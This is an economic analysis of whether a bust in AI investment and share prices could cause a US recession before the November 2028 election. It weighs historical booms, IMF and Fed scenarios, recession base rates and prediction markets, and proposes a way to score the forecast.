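| Australian mining | 2005–12 | No |
| US oil, including shale | 2003–14 | No |

The dates of the booms are theirs, and the last column follows the usual dating of recessions in each country. Australia's mining boom was more than five times as large, relative to GDP, as the AI boom had been by mid-2025. Mining companies cut investment heavily after 2012, but the central bank lowered interest rates, the currency fell and house building picked up. The country had no recession until the pandemic.

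Six booms are too few to give a reliable probability, and the researchers picked large ones. But the record is clearly less uniform than Gensler's examples suggest. Growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it, and the slowdown after the dot-com boom was especially sharp. After an average slowdown, an economy that had been growing at 2 or 3% would still be growing. Gensler's phrase from May, "recessions or softening", describes this evidence better than his prediction of a recession in November.

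### Which precedent fits best

The telecoms half of the internet boom is the closest match to the AI boom. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, the dot-com episode is the best comparison for share prices, and AI data centres, like fibre-optic networks, risk having too few users. Investment rose by about 2 percentage points of GDP in both booms, counting the whole IT boom in the earlier case. Both also involved a mix of rich companies and heavily indebted newcomers, and in both, suppliers helped finance their customers' purchases.

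AI differs from telecoms in ways that should make a bust less severe. Customers are using nearly all the computing power the industry can supply, whereas most of the fibre-optic cable lay unused. The hyperscalers also earn far more than the telecoms companies did, and the S&P 500 is much cheaper relative to earnings than it was in 2000. But full data centres are only partly reassuring, because AI labs keep today's prices low partly with investors' money and the industry plans to build much more capacity.

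The AI boom may leave behind less of value than earlier booms did. Companies found uses for much of the spare cable within a decade, because glass fibre in the ground barely ages. The investor Paul Kedrosky told The Ringer (2026) that companies eventually abandoned about half of the railway track they had built in the peak years of the mid-nineteenth century. AI chips may be out of date in five years or so. That is bad for anyone who lent money against them, but it also means a glut would shrink quickly once companies stopped buying.

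Ahamed thinks the railways are the more useful comparison. In June, he pointed out that AI companies were borrowing more and that war in the Middle East, like the Franco-Prussian War, might cut off foreign money. Credit tightened in October, which makes his comparison look better than it did in June.

But the crash of 1873 was so destructive partly because banks were vulnerable to runs. Cooke had put money that depositors could withdraw on demand into an unfinished railway. The US had no central bank to lend to sound banks in a panic, and no deposit insurance to reassure savers. AI companies also depend less on debt than the railways did, and most have years to repay it. For AI to cause a slump like that of the 1870s, lenders would have to fund a much larger share of the investment, and their losses would have to reach the banks.

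The precedents support Gensler's use of the dot-com bust as a yardstick, though in 2001 that meant huge losses for shareholders and a small fall in output. They give less support to his certainty that a recession must follow. The hyperscalers differ from the telecom companies WorldCom and Global Crossing mainly because they can pay for most of their own construction, and that difference will shrink if AI companies borrow as much in 2027 as Goldman Sachs expects.

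## Would a bust cause a recession?

A fall in share prices leads to a recession only if companies and households then spend much less, across most of the economy and for more than a few months. If investors decide that Nvidia is worth $1 trillion less than it was yesterday, that alone does not reduce output or put anyone out of work.

A bust could cause a recession in three ways. Companies may build fewer data centres, people who own shares may feel poorer, and lenders may become stricter with businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Barr described the first two in the speech of 16 November that Richter quotes. He thought this could happen even if AI greatly raised productivity, because investors may have expected the profits too soon.

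### Fewer data centres

The direct loss of output is roughly:

> AI investment as a share of GDP × the fall in that investment × the part that Americans produce

Suppose AI investment is 2.6% of GDP, the middle of Gensler's range, and falls by 30%. If half of what companies were buying came from abroad, US output falls by 2.6% × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.4%.

The 2.6% figure is too high for 2026, when about 2% is a better estimate, but it may be right for 2027. Bank of America expects the five biggest spenders to invest nearly $1.08 trillion that year. If about 80% of that goes to the US, as in 2026, the US portion would be roughly 2.6% of GDP.

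The share produced in the US is harder to estimate. Computer equipment and parts make up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026), and American chip companies make many of their products in Asia. GDP covers only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported equipment, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $4 billion.

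Economists' estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 range from none to 92%, mainly because they treat imports differently. The more careful estimates below come from The Spokesman-Review, CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026), Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026), TMGM's *US GDP* and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

| Who made the estimate | Period | AI's effect on US growth |
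|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "basically zero" |
| Capital Economics | 2025 | +0.3 points, and about the same expected in 2026 |
| Morningstar | 2025 | +0.4 points |
| TD Securities | Fourth quarter of 2025 | nearly −0.6 points, at an annual rate |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | +0.73 points, at an annual rate |

The Federal Reserve economists also found that net imports of computers and their parts took 0.45 points off growth in that quarter. Axios' wording suggests that the 0.73 points are what remained after subtracting these imports. If so, AI spending added about 1.2 points before imports, and Americans produced roughly three-fifths of what companies bought. If the imports still have to be subtracted, AI's net contribution was only 0.28 points, and Americans produced under two-fifths. The half assumed above lies between these two shares.

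Quarterly figures can also be misleading because companies may import chips well before they install them. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler told Kommersant that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, partly because companies were buying ahead of a new tariff on solar cells and related products. That figure leaves out the growth added by investment in the same equipment. The economy still grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, its fastest in three years.

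Economists also have to decide what counts as AI. Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, attributed all the growth in trade in computer services to AI and conceded that this probably overstated AI's contribution. AI can also dominate investment while adding little to GDP. TD Securities estimated that AI accounted for 87% of the growth in fixed investment in 2025, but thought imports more than cancelled the benefit to GDP in the last quarter.

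Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics estimates that a 10% fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off GDP growth. The formula gives the same result if AI investment is 2% of GDP and half of it is spent on US-made goods and services. On those assumptions, a 30% fall would reduce GDP by about 0.3%.

The economy would also lose the boost from rising AI investment. Assuming that boost is 0.3 percentage points a year, an economy growing at 2.3% would slow to 2% if AI investment stopped rising, and to about 1.7% if it fell by 30%. AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. If companies undid the whole increase and half of it was imported, output would fall by 0.6%, which would not be enough to cause a recession by itself.

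### Poorer shareholders

Cuts in household spending would probably do more damage than cuts in spending by the builders. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, compared parts of the US where people own many shares with parts where they own few. It estimated that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. Other estimates mostly range from 2 to 5 cents.

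Applying that figure requires an estimate of how much stock American households own. According to Gensler, US shares were worth about $67 trillion in September 2025, and prices have risen by about a tenth since. If households own two-thirds of those shares, directly or through funds and pensions, their holdings are worth about $50 trillion. The two-thirds share is a rough assumption, and foreign investors own much of the rest.

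| Fall in US shares | Households lose | Spending falls by (at 3.2 cents) | As a share of GDP | Range at 2 to 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 trillion | $160 billion a year | 0.5% | 0.3–0.8% |
| 20% | $10 trillion | $320 billion | 1.0% | 0.6–1.6% |
| 30%, which Rogoff thought plausible | $15 trillion | $480 billion | 1.5% | 0.9–2.3% |
| 49%, as in 2000–02 | $24.5 trillion | $784 billion | 2.5% | 1.5–3.8% |

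Output would fall somewhat less than spending, because households also buy imports.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics made a similar estimate for CBS News. He thinks that past gains in share prices are adding about 0.5 points to growth in 2026, and that a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn this into a drag of 0.5 points. Growth would then be one point lower, which he called "a sharp slowdown in GDP growth versus a recession". His drag is half the 1% in the table, possibly because he is looking at a single year, while households can take about two years to adjust their spending fully.

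The whole stock market matters much more here than AI shares alone. At the start of December, chip shares were still 45% below their high, but the S&P 500 was only about 5% below its peak. On the figures above, a 5% fall in the index would lower yearly spending by about a quarter of a percent of GDP if it lasted. To reduce spending much more than that, a crash in AI shares would have to bring down the other big companies in the index, or be large enough to lower the index much further without them.

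American consumers may now be unusually sensitive to share prices. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* calculates that total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, too little to explain why consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter (later revised to 4.2%). It concludes that people are dipping into savings and that richer households are probably spending some of their stock market gains. In August, Knightley said in Bloomberg's *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* (2026) that high-income households accounted for most of the growth in consumer spending.

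But rich households tend to spend less of each extra dollar than poorer ones do, so 5 cents is probably too high for them. Some of their spending also depends on high salaries, which would survive a moderate fall in the market. Consumer spending hardly grew in October, when share prices were falling, but one month is too short to show whether the two were connected.

### Dearer credit for everyone else

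A furniture maker has no data centres, but it may need to replace a loan just after lenders have lost money on AI. If lenders charge it more or refuse to lend, the company puts off buying new machines. *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as saying that AI-linked companies now make up a large part of both stock and credit markets, so losses there would reach many lenders.

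Funds that invest with borrowed money could make this happen quickly. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $200 million to buy $300 million of shares, three times its own money. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $270 million, and the fund has $70 million left after subtracting its debt. If its lender insists on the original ratio, the fund can hold no more than $210 million of shares and has to sell $60 million, equal to a fifth of its original $300 million holding.

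The fund will sell whatever it can sell easily, which may include shares and bonds of companies outside AI. If many funds do this at once, prices fall again and the funds have to sell more. Barr worried more about this selling than about direct losses on AI debt, though he thought the largest banks had enough capital to limit the damage.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much lending would shrink, but a small cut would matter. Business investment outside AI is very roughly 12% of GDP. If companies reduced it by 5%, and a quarter of the reduction fell on imports, output would be about 0.45% lower, which is more than the loss from a 30% fall in AI investment.

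So far, the autumn's squeeze on AI borrowers has mostly spared other businesses. Much of the credit risk therefore lies in a sudden loss of confidence, which is hard to forecast from today's lending figures.

### What it would take

The table combines the three effects over one year. It assumes that AI investment has reached 2.6% of GDP, that half of it is American and that households cut spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar they lose. It also assumes that the economy would otherwise have grown by 2.3%.

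| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment falls by | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| All US shares fall by | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Other business investment falls by | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| *Output lost through AI investment* | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| *Output lost through household spending* | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| *Output lost through tighter credit* | 0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Total loss | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
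| Growth that year | 1.7% | 0.7% | −0.9% |

Output falls over the year only in the severe case. But the table leaves out the spending cuts by builders who lose their jobs and shops that lose customers. If each dollar of lost output led to another 50 cents of losses, the moderate case would reduce output by 2.4%, and growth would be slightly below zero. The 2.3% growth forecast may also include some boost from AI, which would disappear in a bust.

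Timing matters just as much. If the same 2.4% loss were spread evenly over two years, the economy would still grow by about 1% a year. Share prices took more than two and a half years to fall 49% after March 2000, which gave households time to adjust and the Federal Reserve time to respond.

It therefore seems that a bust would cause a recession only if the whole stock market fell by at least a fifth within about a year and AI construction also fell sharply. Even then, a recession might require stricter lending to other companies or a separate shock. The war with Iran could be that shock. The IMF estimates that oil above $130 a barrel until the end of March would reduce growth in 2027 by half a percentage point.

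### The IMF's bust scenario

In October the IMF published a scenario in which investors are disappointed by AI's profits or its effect on productivity, and AI investment falls sharply. In this scenario, world output is 1.1% lower and US output 1.8% lower by 2028, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). US shares also lose 20% in 2026, according to UA.News' *IMF chief Georgieva warns of $1 trillion in circular AI financing risks* (2026), but they had not fallen that far by early December.

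The 1.8% is almost certainly a loss relative to the IMF's main forecast, as the world figure is, rather than a fall in output from one year to the next. In that forecast, the US economy grows by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If the whole loss came in one year, the economy would still grow by about 0.5%. Output could fall for a few months within that year, so the scenario comes close to a US recession but doesn't clearly include one.

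The IMF's result is near the 1.6% in the moderate case above, which assumes the same fall in share prices. The IMF's figure may understate the drop from today's pace, because the main forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will cool. A milder version that the IMF published in January took about 0.4 points off growth, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*.

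Petya Koeva Brooks, a deputy research director at the IMF, told Reuters that even the October scenario was unlikely to bring a global recession. But the loss in that scenario is larger for the US than for the world as a whole.

### What officials have said

Officials take a bust seriously, but none of those who spoke in November forecast one. The three scenarios that Fed staff are modelling, as Warsh described them in San Francisco on 16 November, are these:

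- AI raises productivity, workers and investors share the gains, and the economy grows faster than its long-run average with nearly everyone in work.

- Output grows, but AI displaces many workers and unemployment rises.

- Returns on AI disappoint and share prices fall, "leading to an economic slowdown and a more notable rise in unemployment", as AP quotes him.

In the third case, the economy eventually recovers but may never get the productivity gains that investors had paid for, according to Mint's *Could AI boom trigger a jobs crisis?*. Warsh said "slowdown" rather than "recession", though a notable rise in unemployment usually accompanies a recession. He gave no probabilities. "We can't know the future and ought not to pretend otherwise," he said, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*.

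Speaking in Milan the same day, Barr called a bust "one possible scenario among several" and acknowledged that there might be "no AI investment fizzle but a continued boom", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, told CNBC that the world economy was "standing on one leg — the AI leg". But on 19 November she told Bloomberg Television that the IMF did not expect a major correction, only "perhaps a little bit more" of the autumn's decline, according to Asianet Newsable's *IMF’s Georgieva Sees Little More AI Market Correction Ahead*. She put circular financing at about $1 trillion, two-thirds of it debt, and said it was "not yet at the stage where we worry". Barr's figure of more than $100 billion is much smaller because it counts only shareholdings.

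The European Central Bank worries mainly that losses could spread from shares to bonds, because companies now borrow more to build AI infrastructure. Its vice-president, Boris Vujcic, said that risks to financial stability in the euro area "remain elevated". The bank thinks euro-area banks could absorb a shock but that investment funds and other lenders have weaker safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

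The Federal Reserve's survey is weaker evidence than its headline figure suggests. Based on the numbers in Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), the 87% who named AI as a risk works out to 20 of 23 people. Twelve of the 23 named a correction in shares and other risky assets. The Fed wants to know which events would concern people most if they happened, according to its *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. It does not ask how likely the events are, so someone who thinks an AI crash has a 5% chance of happening could reasonably name it. The rise since the spring does show that more of the Fed's contacts are worried, but with so few people, each answer moves the result by more than four points.

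### Rate cuts and other relief

The Fed could respond to a bust by cutting interest rates, which would make mortgages and business loans cheaper and support share prices. In 2001, the Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. That rate is now between 3.75% and 4%, so even a cut to zero would be smaller than the 2001 cut.

Inflation may make the Fed reluctant to use its room to cut rates. In October, consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year earlier on the Fed's preferred measure, and 3.3% higher excluding food and energy, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The Fed's target is 2%. It raised rates in September, and investors put the chance of another increase in December at about 97%, according to Zahn, in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated*.

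But an AI bust would itself reduce inflation. AP reports that several Fed officials blame data-centre construction for raising the prices of chips, electricity and copper. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter after falling for decades. Warsh said in October that AI was increasing demand well before it increased supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pits AI Benefits Against Economic Disruption*. If companies stopped building data centres, that extra demand would disappear first.

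Oil is the bigger obstacle, because the war would keep fuel expensive whatever happened to AI. If inflation stayed near 4%, the Fed would probably still cut rates in a severe slump, but later and more cautiously than in 2001.

In a bust, the federal deficit would widen without any new law, which would help support the economy. When incomes and share prices fall, people pay less tax, and more people claim unemployment benefits. But the government is already borrowing about 6% of GDP a year, and the IMF describes the bond market as fragile. A large new spending programme could push up long-term interest rates and undo part of the benefit. Investors bought Treasuries when they moved out of AI debt in October, which suggests that the government could borrow more in an AI slump, at least at first.

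Lower imports would pass part of the loss to other countries. According to Axios, AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, so chip makers in Asia would lose many orders. The Atlanta Fed's forecasting model estimated in July that trade was taking 1.3 percentage points off second-quarter growth, and Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* (2026) attributed this to a sharp rise in AI-related imports. A bust would shrink that drag, but adding this to the other offsets would count it twice, because the calculations above already leave out the imported half of AI investment.

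A bust would also free workers and money for other uses. Data centres have taken so many construction workers that businesses in some parts of the country cannot find any, according to The National Memo. Investment in other business buildings has fallen since the start of 2025, and housebuilding is falling too. Ten-year Treasury yields have risen by about one percentage point in the past year. Many investors think that AI spending caused most of the rise, although The National Memo doubts this. If the investors are right, a bust would make mortgages cheaper, and some of the electricians who now wire data centres could wire houses instead, much as Australian builders turned to housing after the mining boom.

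That would take time, because a developer needs land, permits and buyers before hiring anyone, and few companies expand while their customers are cutting back. Lower interest rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect. These offsets could probably keep a slow decline in AI from causing a recession, but after a sudden crash they would mostly help shorten one.

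## Why before November 2028, and how the forecast can be judged

In his reported remarks, Gensler gave a deadline but no reason for it. He may have mentioned the election only as a memorable way of saying "within about two years", since it was almost exactly two years away when he spoke. Other people could offer better reasons for a deadline, although not all of those reasons point to 2028.

### Reasons others might give

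Debt is the most obvious reason for the timing. The loans in Moody's warning fall due between 2027 and 2029, and weaker companies will probably have to refinance them at high interest rates. In early October the Wall Street Journal surveyed forecasters, who expected the ten-year Treasury yield to be 4.96% in mid-2027 and 4.78% at the end of that year, according to Mint's *Why economists think higher bond yields are here to stay*. In July they had expected about 4.3% for both dates. Neoclouds pay several percentage points more to borrow than the Treasury does.

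The timing of the Federal Reserve's rate rises is also consistent with a recession before the election. Most Wall Street economists expect two or three more rises within four months, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). Rate rises usually take time to slow the economy, so these would hurt most in 2028. But if they helped cause a recession, the AI bubble would not be the only cause.

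Construction schedules give some support for a recession before November 2028. Spending on data centre construction reached a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). If a large site takes about two years to build, those started this autumn will open around the time of the election. A glut would show up only when such sites opened and their owners had to find customers. However, the computing bills that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay will probably peak later in the decade, so a shortage of money at the labs may come after 2028.

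The lifespan of AI chips is evidence both for and against the forecast's timing. If chips last five years, in 2028 companies will have to replace only the relatively few they bought in 2023, and they won't have to replace the huge purchases of 2026 until 2031. But they start deducting the cost from their profits well before then. If the five biggest spenders put 60% of their investment into equipment that lasts five years, as in the earlier example, by 2028 they would be deducting about $225 billion a year for the equipment they bought in 2026 and 2027 alone. That might change the minds of investors who now think AI shares look cheap relative to earnings.

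Politics could make a bust in this period more damaging without making it more likely. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the economist Paul Krugman predicted that if a bust came within two years, the White House and Congress would not agree on any new spending or tax cuts. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports that Jason Furman, another economist in the same discussion, was less sure, because Donald Trump had responded aggressively to the pandemic and might want to sign stimulus cheques.

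Debt and interest rates are the best reasons to expect trouble in 2027 or 2028, but none of the reasons explains why it should come before November 2028 rather than, say, in mid-2029.

### The ordinary risk of a recession

Recessions are common enough that predicting one within two years is less daring than it sounds. By the NBER's dates, the 12 American expansions between 1945 and 2020 lasted about 65 months on average. If the risk is the same every month, then

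> chance of a recession starting within *t* months = 1 − exp(−*t* / average length of an expansion)

For the 24 months to November 2028, this gives 1 − exp(−24/65), or about 31%. Someone who knew nothing about AI and always predicted a recession within two years would be right about three times in ten.

The figure depends on which expansions are counted. Counting only the four that began between 1982 and 2009, which lasted 103 months on average, lowers the chance of a recession to 21%. The age of the present expansion, 79 months in November 2026, doesn't tell us much because only four post-war expansions lasted longer. One of those four ended within two years of reaching that age.

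Gensler did not give a probability. The word "likely" comes from the Tom's Guide headline. If it means 60 or 70%, he was claiming about twice the ordinary risk of a recession. That is a substantial claim, but much weaker than the headlines that said the bubble *will* cause one.

### What forecasters and bettors expect

Most forecasters expect growth to continue. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) summarises the Philadelphia Fed's latest survey as showing continued growth and a low probability of a fall in output. The Business Times reports that the big banks expect the economy to grow by 1.9 to 2.5% in 2027, after about 2.6% in 2026. They think AI investment will keep rising, but more slowly.

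In November, a New York Fed model based on the gap between long-term and short-term Treasury yields put the chance of a recession by October 2027 at 12.4% (Pringle, 2026, *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*). Economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal in July put the chance within 12 months at 25% on average, down from 33% in April (Financial News, 2026). Both estimates cover about one year, so the table below extends them to Gensler's two-year period by assuming that the risk stays the same.

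| Estimate | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| NBER dates since 1945 | 17% | 31% |
| NBER dates since 1982 | 11% | 21% |
| Wall Street Journal survey, July 2026 | 25% | 44% |
| New York Fed model, November 2026 | 12% | 23% |

The 44% may be too high, since economists in the same survey put the risk at 63% in October 2022 and no recession followed. Even 44% is less than "likely", and the chance of a recession caused by AI has to be lower still, because the 44% covers recessions from any cause.

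Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, comes closer to Gensler's timetable. He expects a strong 2027 but told clients that the "seeds of the next recession are being sown", partly through AI debt. He also told them that the downturn will be deeper because the government has less room to respond. He did not say when it would start.

Prediction markets are harder to compare with Gensler's forecast because each has its own definition. In early November, traders on Polymarket saw an 8% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026 and a 23% chance by the end of June 2027. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by* and another page with the same title reproduce the rules. The market pays out if at least three events on a list happen within a 90-day window. They include:

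- Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their record high

- a fund that tracks chip shares closing 40% below its record high

- OpenAI or Anthropic declaring bankruptcy

- another company buying OpenAI

- the rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, staying at $1 an hour or less for five days

- the shares of a major hardware supplier, such as Broadcom or the chip maker TSMC, closing 50% below their record high

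Three of these could easily happen while the wider economy grew. Chip shares had probably fallen far enough by early December to meet the second condition, although the economy had grown at an annual rate of more than 2% in each of the year's first three quarters, according to Pringle.

The betting exchange Kalshi has a contract on a recession in 2027. It pays out if GDP falls for two quarters in a row between the last quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2027, according to Robinhood's *Recession in 2027*. This rule is a poor substitute for the NBER's judgement. It would have missed the 2001 recession, which Gensler uses as his benchmark, because GDP did not fall for two consecutive quarters that year. It would also have counted the first half of 2022 as a recession, which the NBER did not.

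The prices are not very reliable either. The contract cost 30 cents in May, which implies a chance of about 30%. In June, CoinRithm's *Recession in 2027* showed 46% on a day with less than a dollar of trading. The contract also expires almost a year before Gensler's deadline.

### The three weeks after the interview

Share prices fell sharply at first, with the S&P 500 losing 8.6% in the week to 20 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Worst Week Since 2020, S&P 500 In Correction Territory*. The index fell 3.7% on the Friday, its seventh daily loss in a row, and ended more than 10% below its October record, a fall that investors call a correction. Nvidia lost 14% that day despite having just reported excellent results.

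Anthropic went public at $83 a share, above its planned range. On 19 November the shares reached $115.10 before closing 17% above the offer price. The next day they fell 8.5% to $88.91, according to The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year*. That left people who bought in the offering with a 7% gain, and anyone who bought at the peak with a 23% loss in a day. Still, the company had completed the largest share sale in history during a rout in AI shares, so investors were still willing to invest in AI.

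The market then rebounded after Huang returned to Nvidia. According to Yardeni, the S&P 500 lost only 3.1% over November as a whole, but its technology sector lost 9.7% and chip shares lost 11.7%.

The repricing that Gensler predicted had therefore begun in AI shares, though they were already falling when he spoke. Yardeni can point out that the wider market did not crash. A correction is also weak evidence that something worse will follow. Only five of the past 15 corrections from record highs became bear markets, according to Chris Larkin of the broker E*TRADE in CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026). The market then bounced on news about one company's chief executive, so some of November's fall had little to do with either man's argument.

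The economic data were weaker than in October but did not suggest a recession. The Labor Department reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November and cut its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But retirements and low immigration may have lowered the number of new jobs the US needs to keep unemployment steady, and some economists quoted by Hindustan Times think that number is close to zero.

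A common warning sign of recession is the three-month average unemployment rate rising half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Pringle reports that in October the rise was zero. RTTNews' *Philly Fed Index Plunges To Six-Month Low In November* (2026) reports that two regional manufacturing indexes fell steeply in November, the Philadelphia Fed's from 20.9 to 6.3 and the New York Fed's from 25.5 to 7.8. Both stayed above zero, which means that more firms still reported growth than decline.

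Credit was tight for weak AI borrowers, though CoreWeave still had plenty of lenders for its Meta contract in December. Investors are becoming doubtful about the spending. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest technology companies to cut capital spending within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America*. If those managers are right, Gensler's plateau could begin in the first half of 2027.

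Three weeks is too short a time to test a two-year forecast. So far, AI shares have behaved more as Gensler expected, and the economy has behaved more as Yardeni expected.

### How earlier warnings fared

In 2025 two members of an online forum bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. The sceptic put up $5,000 against $25,000, so the bet was fair if the chance of a crash was one in six. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set three conditions, of which two had to come true:

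- OpenAI's yearly revenue falls below $1.6 billion.

- Anthropic's yearly revenue falls below $400 million.

- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter.

None of these conditions was anywhere near being met by December 2026, when Anthropic was earning more than $400 million every three days, so the sceptic has almost lost. But the conditions were so extreme that even a severe slump in AI shares would not have met them, and chip shares did slump.

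David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, was more cautious. Common Dreams reports that in October 2025 he expected a "drawdown" in the stock market over the next year or two. The correction of November 2026 came within that period, so he was right. But he had not said how large the fall would be, and falls of 10% are common.

Gensler's warning would not have helped most investors much either. Worries about an AI bubble were already widespread on 12 December 2025, when the S&P 500 slipped from the previous day's record to close at 6,827 in the sell-off described in the Los Angeles Times' *Tumbling tech stocks drag Wall Street to its worst day* (2025). At its low on 20 November 2026, the index was still higher than that, at 6,910. Chip shares had roughly doubled by the middle of June 2026 and then lost more than 40%, yet on 20 November they were still 18.7% higher than at the start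 of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. Somebody who bet against them at the start of the year and held the bet until then would have lost money despite the crash.

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings also warned of a bubble in October 2025 but refused to say when it would burst. In July 2026 they wrote in *Updating our AI bubble call* that it was still inflating and that nobody could predict when a bubble would burst. It was wise not to give a date, but without one the passing of time can never prove them wrong, so Gensler deserves some credit for setting a deadline.

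### A fair test

Gensler's wording makes the forecast hard to judge. If slower growth counts as a "softening", the banks that expect a fairly good 2027 are predicting one too. Wilkins quotes him as saying "start to happen", so he could claim success if the economy had barely begun to weaken by the election.

A recession might also have a cause other than AI. After the war with Iran began, Kalshi's odds of a recession in 2026 rose from 23.1% to 31.6%, according to Econbrowser's *Betting on Recession 2026*, although AI had not changed. An AI bust and an oil shock could also happen together. In early December the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a scenario with both, in which world growth is 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 lower in 2028. The OECD's chief economist said the scenario was not a prediction, according to Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom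 Scenario’*.

It would therefore be fairer to score the bust, the recession, its cause and the date separately. The thresholds below are suggestions, and others would be reasonable if people agreed on them in advance.

| Mark | What would earn it | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bust | Chip shares stay at least 40% below their peak for six months, and the five biggest spenders' quarterly capital expenditure falls at least 20% from its peak | Shares have fallen far enough, but not for long enough. Spending is still rising |
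| Recession | The NBER dates a new recession. Slower growth does not count | No sign of one |
| Cause | AI shares and investment fall before jobs and spending elsewhere do, and most economists in a survey name AI as the main cause | Too early |
| Date | The NBER puts the start before 7 November 2028, election day | Too early |

The Kent Clark Center's *Survey 21* (2026) has a good model for the questions on the recession and its date. It asks economists for the probability that the next NBER-determined recession will start in a given quarter. Relying on the NBER's determination avoids arguments about what "softening" means.

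Under this test, if oil prices or the Fed caused a recession in 2028 while AI companies kept building, Gensler would get credit for predicting the recession and its date, but not for his argument that the AI bubble would cause it. If AI investment collapsed and the economy kept growing, Gensler would be right about the bubble and Yardeni would be right about the recession. Neocloud bankruptcies would not count for either man, because both expect them.

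A recession before the November 2028 election would be modest evidence that Gensler understood the risk better than other people. If his warning meant a 70% chance of recession, compared with the ordinary 31%, a recession would be about 2.3 times as likely under his figure as under the ordinary one. The absence of a recession would be about equally strong evidence against his figure. Whether he was right about the cause would be better evidence of his judgement, because recessions that start with a collapse in technology investment are much rarer than recessions in general.

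Election night will also be too early to judge the forecast. The NBER announced the 2001 recession about eight months after it began, and the 2007 recession a year after. If a recession begins in the autumn of 2028, Americans may vote without knowing it, and the NBER may not announce it until late 2029.
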